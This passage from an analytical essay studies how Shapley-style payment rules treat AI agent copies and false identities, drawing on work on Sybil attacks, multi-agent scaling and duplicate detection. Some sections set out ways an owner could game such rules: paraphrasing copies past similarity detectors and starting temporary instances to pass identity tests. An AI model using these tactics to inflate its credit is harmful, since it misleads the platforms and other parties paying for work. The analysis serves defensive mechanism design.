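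In both games the extra-name effect shrinks steadily as the copy becomes more productive and is zero at $q=1$. This follows from Shapley's condition about adding games together, because each game is a mixture, with weight $q$ on a game where every program does a separate job and weight $1-q$ on a game where a second program is useless. In the game of separate jobs, no job involves more than one of A's programs, so it makes no difference how A names them. The whole effect comes from the game where a second program is useless, where it is 1/6 in one direction or the other.

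More names make the effect larger. If A runs $k$ programs under $k$ names and B still has one, the extra-name effect is

$$\mp\,(1-q)\,\frac{k-1}{2(k+1)},$$

negative in the partner game and positive in the rival game. With five programs it is a third of $1-q$, and it can never exceed half.

### Why the sign changes

*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) studies two players who merge their resources in the hands of one of them, which is the reverse of A using two names instead of one. Under the Shapley value and other rules based on arrival orders, the two gain from merging if the other players make them less complementary, and lose if the other players make them more complementary.

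With only one other party, the condition becomes an exact formula. Let

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta={}&\big[v(A_1,A_2,B)-v(A_1,B)-v(A_2,B)+v(B)\big]\\&-\big[v(A_1,A_2)-v(A_1)-v(A_2)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the amount by which A's two programs add more together than separately when B is there, and the second is the same amount when B is absent. The extra-name effect is $\Delta/6$. In the partner game, the programs add nothing without B, so the second bracket is 0. With B there, they overlap, and the first bracket is $-(1-q)$. In the rival game, they already overlap without B, so the second bracket is $-(1-q)$. With B there, some program is running anyway, so each of A's programs adds $q$ and the first bracket is 0.

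The formula also covers the cases from earlier sections. When A splits a service into translating and checking, both of which the job needs, $\Delta=1$ and A gains 1/6. An empty name gives $\Delta=0$. For three interchangeable data points, $\Delta$ determines whether the shell company attack is profitable. A can therefore gain the same 1/6 from splitting a service as from adding a redundant copy when there is a rival, even though the parts of a split are useless without each other and the copies can replace each other.

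The partner game has a counterpart in labour economics. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) modelled two groups of workers who must each reach an agreement with the same firm and decide beforehand whether to form one union or two. They form one if the firm can substitute one group for the other, and two if it needs both. Similarly, A's copies are substitutes and do better under one name, while its translating and checking programs are complements and do better under two. Their model uses strategic bargaining, so the pattern also appears without averaging over arrival orders.

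If A can choose, it will therefore use one name in the partner game and two in the rival game. A platform that makes every running instance register separately isn't neutral between A and B either, because it takes $(1-q)/6$ from A when B is a partner and gives A the same amount when B is a rival.

### Two tests that agree only for redundant copies

The literature has two tests of whether a rule is safe against extra identities, and they compare different steps. Yokoo and colleagues use the first, which holds an agent's skills fixed and varies only the names under which it declares them. Work on voting, such as *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013), likewise keeps a player's total weight fixed. A rule fails this test if the extra-name effect is positive, meaning that A earns more from the same two programs under two names than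 under one.

Han and colleagues call a rule replication-robust if a player that replicates receives no more in total across its identities than it received before. This compares one program under one name with two programs under two names, so it combines the effect of the extra program with the effect of the extra name.

The two tests agree on the Shapley value for a redundant copy, because the extra-work effect is zero. Both show a gain of 1/6 in the rival game, matching Han and colleagues' general formula, and no gain in the partner game.

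For a productive copy, the tests can give opposite results. In the partner game at $q=1$, A's pay rises from 1/2 to 1 when it adds a second program under a second name. Under the before-and-after test, this is a successful manipulation. But the customer now gets two manuals instead of one, B's pay has also doubled, and A would have earned the same 1 under a single name. To pass the test, a rule would have to pay A no more than 1/2 out of a total of 2, so A would translate the second manual for nothing. Han and colleagues don't recommend such a rule, because they assume that replicas are redundant, and their inequality should not be kept once that assumption is dropped.

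The disagreement is even stranger at $q=1/2$. A's payoff in the partner game rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the rule fails the before-and-after test. Yet the second name reduced A's payoff by 1/12, and the whole rise comes from the extra work. In the rival game A gains 7/12, of which 1/2 is what the new program adds to the total and 1/12 is a transfer from B. The before-and-after change in A's payoff doesn't separate the effect of the work from the effect of the name.

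Burnat and Davidson use one inequality to compare a provider's total pay before and after it divides its data, with or without adding copies. In their main experiment, eight providers held 60 examples each. Dividing one provider's data among three names multiplied its Shapley pay by 1.60, and dividing it and adding exact duplicates multiplied it by 1.74. Under a rule that paid the same amount for every example, the multiples were 1.00 and 1.77. Most of the gain under the Shapley value therefore appeared without any duplication. The source of the rest is harder to determine because the experiment has no case of a provider submitting duplicates under a single name.

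Their remedy can go wrong when applied to workers instead of data. In its simplest form, it keeps one representative of each set of identical items before measuring what the data is worth, which reduced the gain from duplicates from 1.74 to 0.96. If we applied it to A's two identical programs at $q=1$, it would value the job at 1 instead of 2 because it would not count the second manual.

The fixed-resources test has a gap too, since a rule can pass it and still reward useless copies. A rule that pays for each unit of skill passes automatically, but in the rival game at $q=0$ that rule pays A 1/2 for one program and 2/3 for two. A designer who also worries about useless copies therefore has to check separately what A gains by making one.

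### Which results survive when copies do work

Yokoo and colleagues' impossibility theorem still holds when A could also have started a productive copy, because A can still split the skills it has. The proof compares two ways of assigning the same skills to names, without adding any. The Owen value's protection still holds for the same reason. It gives A the one-name amount in both games for every $q$, provided the designer knows that A owns both names.

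Results that assume the copy is redundant do not apply when the copy does extra work. These include Han and colleagues' proof that a copier gains under the Shapley value and the case for similarity discounts. In the rival game, the copier still gains a total of $(1+5q)/6$ when $q$ is positive, but most of that gain comes from the extra work once $q$ exceeds 1/7.

The Banzhaf value is a middle case. Han and colleagues connect its neutrality towards a single redundant replica with a property called 2-efficiency, which says that two players who merge receive what they received separately. This property holds whether or not the players are redundant, so A's Banzhaf pay for two programs is $(1+q)/2$ in the partner game and $(1+3q)/2$ in the rival game, under one name or two. The second name therefore adds nothing to A's pay at any $q$, but the second program raises it whenever $q>0$, so the Banzhaf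 value still fails the before-and-after test in those cases. With two names, the payments also still exceed the total by $(1-q)/4$ in the partner game and fall short by the same amount in the rival game.

*Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) proves a less familiar impossibility result that applies directly to redundant copies. It studies agreements that give every member of a group the use of all the members' resources. If A makes such an agreement with an empty account, either name can do the translating, so the account becomes a redundant copy of A. Cho and Ju call a rule neutral if these agreements never change the group's total pay. They prove that when any players can make them, no neutral rule both pays out the whole value and gives nothing to players who add nothing.

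With three players, the proof starts with a job worth 1 that needs A and B, while C has nothing to offer. If B and C share their resources, the job needs A and either B or C. A job that needs A and C becomes the same game if B and C share. Since sharing can't change the pair's total, B must earn as much in the first job as C does in the second. The same argument applies to the other pairs, and the only payments that fit are 1/2 for each needed player.

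Now suppose a job needs all three players. If B and C share, it again needs A and either B or C, so B and C must receive 1/2 between them. By the same reasoning, so must A and B, and A and C. Adding the three pairs' totals gives 3/2 but counts every player twice, so the three players together receive only 3/4 of a job worth 1.

Unlike Yokoo and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't require equal pay for equal contributions, so it still applies if a designer is willing to treat identical players differently. But neutrality forbids losses as well as gains, which makes it a stronger requirement than protection against abuse. The Shapley value violates it in the partner game by paying A too little. The theorem also covers only the sharing of existing resources, so it doesn't cover a copy that translates another manual.

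### When copying costs something

So far A has made its copies for free. Suppose a second program costs $c$, and A pays all of it. The program is worth having if it adds more than it costs, that is, if $q>c$. But A will compare $c$ with what it expects to receive.

| Game | Value the copy adds | A's gain under one name | A's gain under two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | $q$ | $q/2$ | $(4q-1)/6$ |
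| Rival | $q$ | $q$ | $(1+5q)/6$ |

In the partner game, A makes too few copies. If $q=0.4$ and $c=0.25$, the second program would leave A and B better off by 0.15 in total. But A's pay would rise by only 0.2 under one name and 0.1 under two, both less than $c$, so A doesn't start it. Under two names, the copy lowers A's pay when $q$ is below 1/4, even if the copy is free. A also preferred to hide a spare program from a rule that pays for skills when $q$ was below this same threshold.

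Economists call this the hold-up problem. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) describe a chef who could spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon on a yacht. The skipper owns the yacht, so the chef would later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef expects to get a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the 100, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owned the yacht, the chef would split the 240 with the tycoon alone, and the chef's 120 would be enough to cover the 100.

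Hart and Moore prove that people invest too little when they pay for their own investments and divide the returns by the Shapley value, as long as an investment is worth at least as much in a larger group. They also show that if only one person has an investment to make, that person should own all the assets. If B is indispensable because of its press and not its skill, A could buy the press and would then keep the full 0.4. But B may also have investments to make, such as a faster press, and would have less reason to make them after selling the press.

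*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying AI agents the Shapley value of output net of running costs, so that an expensive agent doesn't get full credit for good work. Subtracting costs changes A's decision only if a group can leave the copy switched off when it isn't worth running. B then shares the cost, and A gains $(q-c)/2$ under one name, which is 0.075 in the example, so A starts the program. If every group that contains the copy has to bear its cost, the Shapley value charges the whole cost to A, and A's decision stays the same. Subtracting costs could therefore work for a monthly computing bill, but not for money A has already spent by the time the parties bargain.

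Another approach changes the arrival orders. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual average includes orders in which a derived dataset arrives before the data it came from. Their rule uses records of how each contribution was produced to place it after its sources. They found that ignoring these dependencies shifts pay towards redundant derivatives and away from useful upstream data and services.

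If we apply the rule to A's copy and place the copy after both A's original program and B, the copy earns $q$ in either game. A then starts it whenever it is worth having, but B gets nothing for printing the second manual. In the partner game, A also earns $q/2$ more by listing the copy separately than by running both programs under one name. The rule therefore gives A good reasons to copy but fails the fixed-resources test.

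In the rival game, A makes too many copies, but only if it can name them separately. With $q=0.2$ and $c=0.3$, a second program adds 0.2 in value and costs 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1. If both programs share one name, the second would raise A's pay by only 0.2, so A wouldn't start it. If they have separate names, the second raises A's pay from 0.6 to about 0.933. That gain of 0.333 exceeds the cost, so A starts the program and nets 0.033, while B loses 0.133. Hart and Moore's proof of underinvestment doesn't apply here, because a separately named program is worth 1 on its own but only 0.2 to a group that already has one.

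If B also starts a second program under a second name, its pay rises from 0.467 to 0.8, again a gain of 0.333 for a cost of 0.3. A third program would cost either seller more than it added in pay. With two programs each, the sellers are left with 0.5 apiece after costs, compared with 0.6 before either made a copy.

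## How much another copy of the same AI adds

The value $q$ that a second program adds when the first is already running depends on the task as well as the program. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in which $q$ started high, fell to roughly zero and then recovered, although the copies did not change.

Sixteen instances of the model Claude Opus 4.6 were writing a C compiler. At first, many separate tests were failing. Each instance picked a different one, and lock files stopped two instances from claiming the same test. When the instances then tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so running sixteen didn't help.

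Carlini got around this by using an established compiler, GCC, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only for the rest. The copies could then look for different bugs in different files, which made them productive again.

### Work that can be divided

How much extra copies add also depends on what the customer will pay for. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on programs of 4 to 32 modules, with five bugs in each module. On the 32-module programs, a single agent took 15.3 minutes and a parallel team took 4.1, at about twice the input cost. On the 4-module programs, the team was slower, taking 3.5 minutes to the single agent's 2.4. These times are modelled and assume that the checks between rounds are instant. If each check takes five minutes,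 the team is only 1.3 times as fast as the single agent on the largest programs, down from 3.7 times.

The single agent also fixed every bug, so the extra copies add cost but no value if the customer pays for a repaired program and doesn't mind waiting. But if the customer needs the repair within five minutes, a single agent earns nothing, while the team earns the full price.

A copy can also do harm, which makes $q$ negative. In an example from Li and colleagues, a shop's software must apply a discount once, in either the pricing module or the checkout module. Two agents each add the discount to their own module, so the customer gets it twice. Either edit alone earns 2 points, and a third agent's unrelated repair to the receipts earns 1. The pricing and receipt edits together earn 3 points, but all three edits earn only 1. The checkout agent's marginal contribution to the other two is therefore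 −2. A coordinator who tests combinations first can leave out the checkout edit, which raises that contribution to 0.

In 28 test runs, a rule that combined all the edits solved the 17 without a conflict and none of the 11 with one. Rules that tested the edits first solved all 28. A single agent also solved all 28, usually in one call, so the extra copies used more computation on these small tasks without solving more of them.

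Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. On a financial analysis benchmark, the average score rose from 0.349 for one agent to 0.631 for a team whose coordinator assigned regulatory news, company filings and operations to different agents. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, the score fell from 0.568 for one agent to as low as 0.170 for a team. One agent can craft a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory everyone could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. On software repairs, single agents scored 0.522 and teams scored between 0.444 and 0.511. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change from using a team was −0.3%.

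These comparisons held the total computing budget fixed, so each member of a team had less computing than an agent working alone. That is closer to dividing one worker's day among several people than to hiring another worker. The losses show that coordination adds overhead, but an owner who pays for a second copy's computing leaves the first copy's budget intact and might do better. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the software results rest on only 20 problems per configuration. Software engineers use *Mythical Man-Month* to refer to the idea that adding people can delay a project. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency per token (a word or piece of a word) doesn't change in a straight line as agents are added. It suggests that structured coordination can keep the overhead down.

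The largest reported deployments have been on work that divides well. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the work among 64 agents so that each had files independent of the others'. The agents still interfered with each other at first, and fixing that took about a day. Willison (2026) reports that the project cost around $165,000 at list prices and that the new version had been running inside Anthropic's Claude Code for nearly a month with hardly anyone noticing.

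Carlini's compiler took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux kernel, though the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's.

Both authors work at Anthropic, which sells the model they used, but the results are public. Neither account includes a run with fewer agents, which is a bigger problem. Sixteen copies wrote a compiler in two weeks, but one copy might have written it in thirty-two weeks, and nobody knows how much the sixteenth copy contributed.

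### Many answers to one question

Copies that repair different files do different work, even if they would answer any question identically. When all the copies answer the same question, an extra copy helps only if it is sometimes right when the others are wrong.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey sampling. Suppose each of $N$ agents is right with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two agents' results is $r$. The share of the team that is right then has variance

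$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1+(N-1)r\big].$$

Independent agents would have $r=0$. The *effective team size* is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

If $r=1/2$, two agents count as 1.33 independent ones and thirty count as 1.94. The total stays below $1/r$, which is 2 here, however many agents join.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, in teams of up to 30. The teams answered hard multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU-Hard and GPQA, and mathematical word problems from GSM-Hard, where the answer can be any number. In the debates, each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice after seeing everyone else's. In the comparison condition, called self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The table gives the results for 30 agents. The effective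 team size is calculated from the variety of their final answers.

| Task | Debate, one model | Self-correction, one model | Debate, three model families | Unanimous after one-model debate | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 80% | 30% |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 2.25 | 47% | 26% |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 76% | 48% |

The fitted ceilings for one-model debate are about 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2, so adding still more agents would hardly change the first column.

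The much higher figure of about 6 for self-correction on free-form mathematics mostly reflects agents giving different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the correlation from whether each agent was right, the ceiling was about 1.4 without peer influence and 1.1 with it. A majority-style vote was right on about 10% of the problems before revision, 28.2% after self-correction and 26.4% after debate. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the agents another attempt, and seeing their peers' answers added nothing measurable.

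Variety would be worth more to someone who can check answers, because a checker can pick out one correct answer among thirty but can do nothing if all thirty are the same and wrong. All thirty were the same and wrong on 26% of the mathematics problems after debate and on only 3% after self-correction. With a reliable test, extra copies may add value because each gives the checker another chance to find a correct answer.

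A low effective team size isn't always bad, because agents that agree on the right answer also lower it. On MMLU-Hard, the thirty debaters were unanimous and right on half the questions. A team that was always right would have an effective size of 1 and wouldn't benefit from more variety. This matters when comparing models. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, was right 87.2% of the time on its own, and five copies of it counted as 1.02 agents after debate. Shared errors explain some of that low figure, but much of it is because the first copy was usually right, so the others had little to add.

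Mixing Qwen with two other small models, Llama and Ministral, raised the effective team size on every task, though a mixed team of thirty agents still had an effective size below three. The fitted ceilings for the mixed teams were higher, at 1.86, 2.85 and 1.80, but the measured values at thirty agents fell well short of them on all three tasks.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found a larger benefit from mixing. Across seven benchmarks, two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. The researchers explain this by counting independent lines of reasoning instead of agents. If each new line removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining uncertainty, then $K$ lines leave $(1-\alpha)^K$ of the original uncertainty. Two agents that reason alike count as one line, so the second removes no more uncertainty.

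The differences can come from the agents' instructions instead of their weights. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, the teams drew on the same three models and differed only in the personas their instructions assigned. On ARC, a set of science questions, four agents with different personas got 85.7% right by voting, against 84.9% for sixteen with the same persona. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sixteen agents with the same persona did better, with 89.7% against 87.3% for two with different personas.

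Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models answering questions without tools. Bertalanič and Fortuna found lower ceilings with a version of Qwen about four times as large and with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, which suggests that stronger models agree with each other even more. They tested a stronger Gemini model only on its own, and didn't test teams whose members had different roles or could search the web. Members of such teams could find different information, and their errors might be less alike.

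### Many readers of one source

Sometimes the copies all depend on the same document. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Marc Bara models this with two kinds of error. The document differs from the truth by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each reader adds a reading error with variance $\nu^2$. If the reading errors are independent, averaging $m$ reports leaves an error variance of

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\nu^2}{m}.$$

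More readers reduce the second term but not the first, so precision, which is one divided by the variance, can't exceed $1/\sigma^2$. If both variances are 1, one report has a precision of 0.5, and thirty-two reports on the same document have a combined precision of 0.97, close to the limit of 1. Thirty-two reports on separate documents with independent errors would have a combined precision of 16.

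Copies of one model are also likely to misread a document in the same way. If their reading errors have correlation $\gamma$, the variance can't fall below $\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2$, however many copies read the document.

Bara tested the model with a small language model that read short memos about invented companies. The language model had to calculate each company's total revenue from three figures in a memo. The totals in the memos differed from the true values by random errors. Bara then combined the language model's reports in two ways, one treating every report as independent evidence and the other accounting for which reports came from the same memo.

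With one report per company, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.0% of the time. When thirty-two reports on the same memo were treated as independent, the intervals contained it only 26.3% of the time, because they became much narrower while the estimates hardly improved. Averaging thirty-two reports reduced the error variance by only about 18%, whereas independent reports would have reduced it by 97%.

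With sixteen reports, coverage was 40.0% when all were on one memo and 92.7% when each was on a separate memo, so the number of reports didn't cause the low coverage. The 92.7% matched the coverage of the method that took account of the sources.

Bara's estimates also give a figure for what the copies were worth. The variances were about 2,519 for the memos and 5,108 for the reading errors, and the correlation between reading errors was about 0.72. The correlation between two reports on one memo is then

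$$r=\frac{2519+0.72\times5108}{2519+5108}\approx0.81,$$

and $1/r$ is about 1.23. By this calculation, any number of copies reading the same memo count as fewer than one and a quarter independent reports. If their reading errors had been independent, the ceiling would have been about 3. A second, different model might therefore add more than another copy of the first, although Bara used only one model and didn't test this.

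*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* also warns against the opposite mistake of counting all the reports on one source as a single observation. A second reading can catch an error in the first. A model's report may also draw on a second source, its training, for relevant evidence that isn't in the document. Bara invented the companies to prevent this in the experiment, but it could happen with real ones.

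### Two opposite errors in analysing AI collectives

One error is to treat every instance as a full contributor, which overstates both evidence and capacity. On GPQA, the thirty debating agents gave unanimous answers to 76% of the questions, and nearly two thirds of those answers were wrong. Someone who counted thirty votes would have been most confident in these unanimous answers.

In the kernel stage of Carlini's project, sixteen instances did the work of one. If a partner had supplied the tests and a rule had divided the project's value equally among all participants, counting each instance separately, the owner of the instances would have received 16/17 of the value. Counting Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations as 1.5 million active workers would be the same error on a larger scale.

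The other error is to treat every copy as a fake. During the earlier stage, the sixteen instances had the same weights and instructions, so a duplicate filter could easily have merged them. But they were fixing different tests, so valuing their work as one copy's would have missed most of it. An effective team size of 1.2 would be equally misleading here, because it measures a team's independent evidence about one answer, and these copies had separate jobs.

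Ignoring productive copies also overlooks how they strengthen their owner's bargaining position. Carlini says the compiler cost $20,000, a fraction of what it would have cost to write it personally, let alone with a whole team. Suppose a compiler is worth $100,000 to A, and B, a contractor, can write one at negligible cost. If A has no alternative, the Shapley value gives each $50,000. If A's copies can write an equally good compiler for $20,000, A can make $80,000 without B. B then adds only the $20,000 saved, which the two share equally, so A gets $90,000 and B gets $10,000. B's share falls by $40,000 even if A never runs the copies.

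That example assumes the two compilers are equally good, and Carlini says the real one isn't yet a full replacement for an ordinary compiler. If A's version were worth only $60,000, A could make $40,000 alone and would get $70,000 by bargaining with B. The copies would still move $20,000 from B to A.

Counting A as one player loses none of this as long as the characteristic function records everything A's sixteen copies can do. That has to be measured, which can take fairly little work for repeated answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to teams of two, three and five agents, and it predicted the results for single-model teams of seven to thirty with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model family. For divisible work, one could run part of the job with fewer copies and compare the output. The results would have to be updated as the work changed. Carlini's sixteen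 instances, for example, went from separate jobs to a single shared one within the same two weeks.

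## Whether a rule can tell a copy from a false name

To measure what A's copies add, a designer must know which names belong to A and what is behind each name. On an open platform, the designer may see only what the names submit. Bara proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that these submissions aren't enough, even in a very simple case.

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two agents both report yes. Each agent is right with probability $p$. If the second agent copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the chance that the answer is yes is $p$. If the two worked independently, the chance is

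$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

With $p=0.7$, these figures are 0.700 and about 0.845. The reports are identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the reports must give the same number for both. The best choice is the midpoint, which is off by about 0.072 either way, because any other number is further off in one of the two cases. Choosing at random doesn't help on average. The rule fails even though it is given each agent's exact reliability.

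The theorem concerns confidence, but payments raise the same problem. Burnat and Davidson point out that one provider with the same data in two accounts submits exactly what two independent providers with that data would submit. They add that a fair payment may still be possible, because a rule can divide one payment equally between the accounts. A lone owner then collects all of it, and two owners get half each. This stops working when one provider lists the data twice and another lists it once, because the listings don't show which two belong to the same provider.

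### Similar wording is a poor guide to common sources

Copies often look alike, so a platform might still use similarity as a clue. Bara tested this with the small language model that estimated invented companies' revenues from short memos. For each of 200 companies, the model produced sets of four reports, either all from one memo or each from a separate memo. Bara then replaced the explanations with stock texts, worded either alike or differently within a set, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. A detector grouped the explanations by similarity and counted each group as one source.

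Changing the wording from similar to different raised the detector's average count by 1.425. Increasing the number of true sources from one to four raised it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a similarity cut-off chosen in advance on other data, the detector merged 62% of the pairs that had similar wording but came from different memos, and separated 85% of the pairs that had different wording but came from the same memo. At every other cut-off, at least one of these two error rates was 85% or higher.

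The experiment used one small model, one kind of document and one detector, and Bara describes it as a deliberately artificial stress test. In ordinary use, copies may well resemble each other more than independent reports do, so similarity would be some evidence of copying. But a party that wants to pass off a copy as new evidence can reword it, for example by having a model paraphrase it. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to what a manipulator could achieve.

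### Grouping submissions before paying for them

Burnat and Davidson designed a payment mechanism that can use any evidence of common origin, including similarity, source records and links between accounts. It first connects submissions that the evidence suggests have the same origin, and treats everything joined by a chain of connections as one group. It then replaces each group with a representative, for instance by keeping one copy of each repeated item, and calculates Shapley values (or values under a related rule) with the groups as players. Finally, it divides each group's payment among the names in that group.

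They prove that the mechanism is exactly false-name-proof under two conditions:

1. The manipulation leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged, so every copy must land in the same group as its original.
2. The manipulator's names together receive the same share of each group's payment as its single name received before.

The second condition fails if a group includes more than one party and splits its payment equally among its names. If the other parties use $g$ names, a party that uses $h$ names instead of one raises its share from $1/(g+1)$ to $h/(g+h)$.

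Burnat and Davidson's main benchmark compares several kinds of evidence. Each figure is a multiple of what the manipulator would receive by being honest, so 1 means no gain.

| Manipulation | No grouping | Grouped by similarity | Grouped by source records | Grouped by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Pure split among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

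Similarity and source records remove the gain from duplicates but not the gain from a pure split. The benchmark's source records could link an altered item to its original, but not two unrelated items from the same provider to each other. The last column assumes perfect knowledge of ownership.

Burnat and Davidson also suggest a way to handle splits without knowing the owner. A designer could remove duplicates by grouping, then pay for each remaining unit of data separately, as Lee and colleagues do. However, if two owners supplied the same unit, the designer would still have to divide the payment for it.

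Grouping independent providers by mistake can be worse than not grouping at all. Burnat and Davidson started with the correct groups and introduced random errors, while one provider submitted near-duplicates under extra names. The gain from the extra names was 1.71 without grouping. Under their mechanism, it was only 1.13 when they removed each correct link with a probability of 40%, but 2.46 when they added each possible false link with the same probability. The false links put honest providers in the manipulator's group, where all names shared the payment equally, so the extra names took part of the honest providers' money. Dividing the payment according to the number of distinct items each party owned reduced the damage. With a false-link probability of 20%, the gain was 1.38 under this rule and 1.80 under equal division.

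A few false links can cause a large false merger. If one of provider A's items resembles one of provider B's, and another of B's resembles one of provider C's, all three end up in one group even if A and C have nothing in common.

The right cut-off for similarity also depends on the data. On film reviews, near-duplicates produced a gain of 1.90 without grouping, and cut-offs from 0.78 to 0.90 reduced this to about 1.01. At 0.95 the mechanism missed the duplicates and the gain was 1.92, while at 0.50 it merged honest providers and the gain was 2.02. On one set of images, the manipulation gained nothing without grouping, but a cut-off of 0.65 created a gain of 2.00. Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a usable range from the data beforehand, and not grouping by similarity if there is none.

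### Testing for a second worker

Grouping would leave out the work of a second identical program, so a designer who wants to pay for that work needs evidence that the second program exists and can work alongside the first.

Yokoo and colleagues assume that doing the work exposes a false claim of skill. This is reasonable if A claims to own a press and has none, but less reasonable if A has one translation program and claims to have two. If B asks A1 for a translation on Monday and A2 for another on Tuesday, the same program can do both.

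Excluding A1 also fails to show whether A2 is a redundant copy or an empty name. In principle, A2 and B could translate the manual without A1 only if A2 were a copy. But B can exclude only the name A1, so A can still run the manual through A1's program and deliver the translation as A2, making an empty name look like a working copy.

Douceur studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which looks at computer networks that have no central authority to check identities. Douceur argues that two remote computers can directly convince a third that they are distinct only by performing a task that one of them couldn't do alone. All the identities have to be tested at the same time, because otherwise a single computer could reuse the same resources to pass under any number of names.

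One of Douceur's tests is a puzzle. The tester sends each name a different random number. Whoever uses the name must find other numbers to put before and after it, so that a scrambling function turns the whole string into one ending in a required number of binary zeros. The only known method is trial and error, and each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the tester can check an answer with a single calculation. If ten names each get a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour, one computer would need ten hours to solve them all.

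Douceur proves, however, that a party with ten times the minimum resources, such as a computer ten times as powerful, can always pass as ten parties. Douceur considers this a failure because the networks in question kept copies of files on several computers for safety, and ten copies offer little safety if one party controls them all. The problem matters less for paying workers. If A translates ten manuals in the time other translators take for one, A has supplied ten translators' work, whether it runs ten programs or one fast one. But passing the test is no reason to let A bargain as ten players, because the test can't show that the names have separate owners.

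Customers who rely on each other's tests also have to coordinate when they run them. Suppose a platform accepts any translator whom three customers recommend, and twelve customers run their tests at different times. By Douceur's argument, a single program can use a different name with each group of three and get four names accepted.

Even simultaneous tests are hard to interpret when copies can be started on demand. Douceur's proofs take each party's resources as given, but an owner of AI agents can often rent more. In *AI Identity*, a survey of methods for identifying AI agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe that running instances in parallel is trivial and that a Sybil attack with agents needs only enough computing power. A could start a second copy for the hour of the test, pass under both names, and then shut the copy down. The result would show that A can provide two translators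 by paying for an hour of computing, but not that a separate program will be running under the name A2 the next day.

Because of the same flexibility, a test can understate A's capacity. If A runs one program because there is only one manual, it might run ten when ten manuals arrive. A's capacity then depends more on the resources needed to add each worker than on a fixed number of workers.

Repeated tests would make it harder to fake capacity for an hour. Douceur suggests this for storage, where a tester can keep asking for new excerpts from data that a computer is supposed to hold. The test data takes up most of the computer's space, which is a drawback unless the data is worth storing anyway. Translators could similarly be tested with real jobs. If A1 and A2 each deliver a different manual by the same deadline, B has evidence of two programs' capacity and also has two manuals to print.

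Real jobs still don't reveal everything in the characteristic function. Two finished manuals show what the full group can produce, but not how useful the second program would be if there were only one manual or if the first program crashed. To find that out, someone would have to change the workload or switch a program off, and A would have to cooperate.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

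Evidence of common ownership and evidence of capacity mostly come from different places.

| Evidence | Common ownership? | Added capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar submissions | No, since rivals may have the same data | No |
| Records of origin | Only if they name the owner | No |
| Agent identifiers | Only if they lead to an owner | No |
| Credentials for human owners | Yes, unless the owner uses someone else's | No |
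| Simultaneous jobs | No | Yes, at the time of the job |
| Measured computing use | No | Only that something was running |

A record of origin can show that one report derives from another. As Bara points out, it can't prove that two reports have no common source, because the record may omit one. If independent reports earn more, suppliers also have a reason to leave out a common source. A signed record can link a program to a particular model, but two rival firms may have licensed the same model.

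Counting agents by their identifiers can give a number that is too low or too high. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of instances can run under one identity, all presenting the same credential. In a survey they cite, 45.6% of organizations ran their agents on shared access keys. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for making agents accountable, lists the opposite case among its threats, a swarm of individually valid agent identities that belong to one adversary. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, no current standard guarantees that AI voters can be counted as distinct entities. A credential tied to a protected area of a particular chip makes cloning more expensive, but Otsuka and colleagues note that an owner can replicate the setup on other machines.

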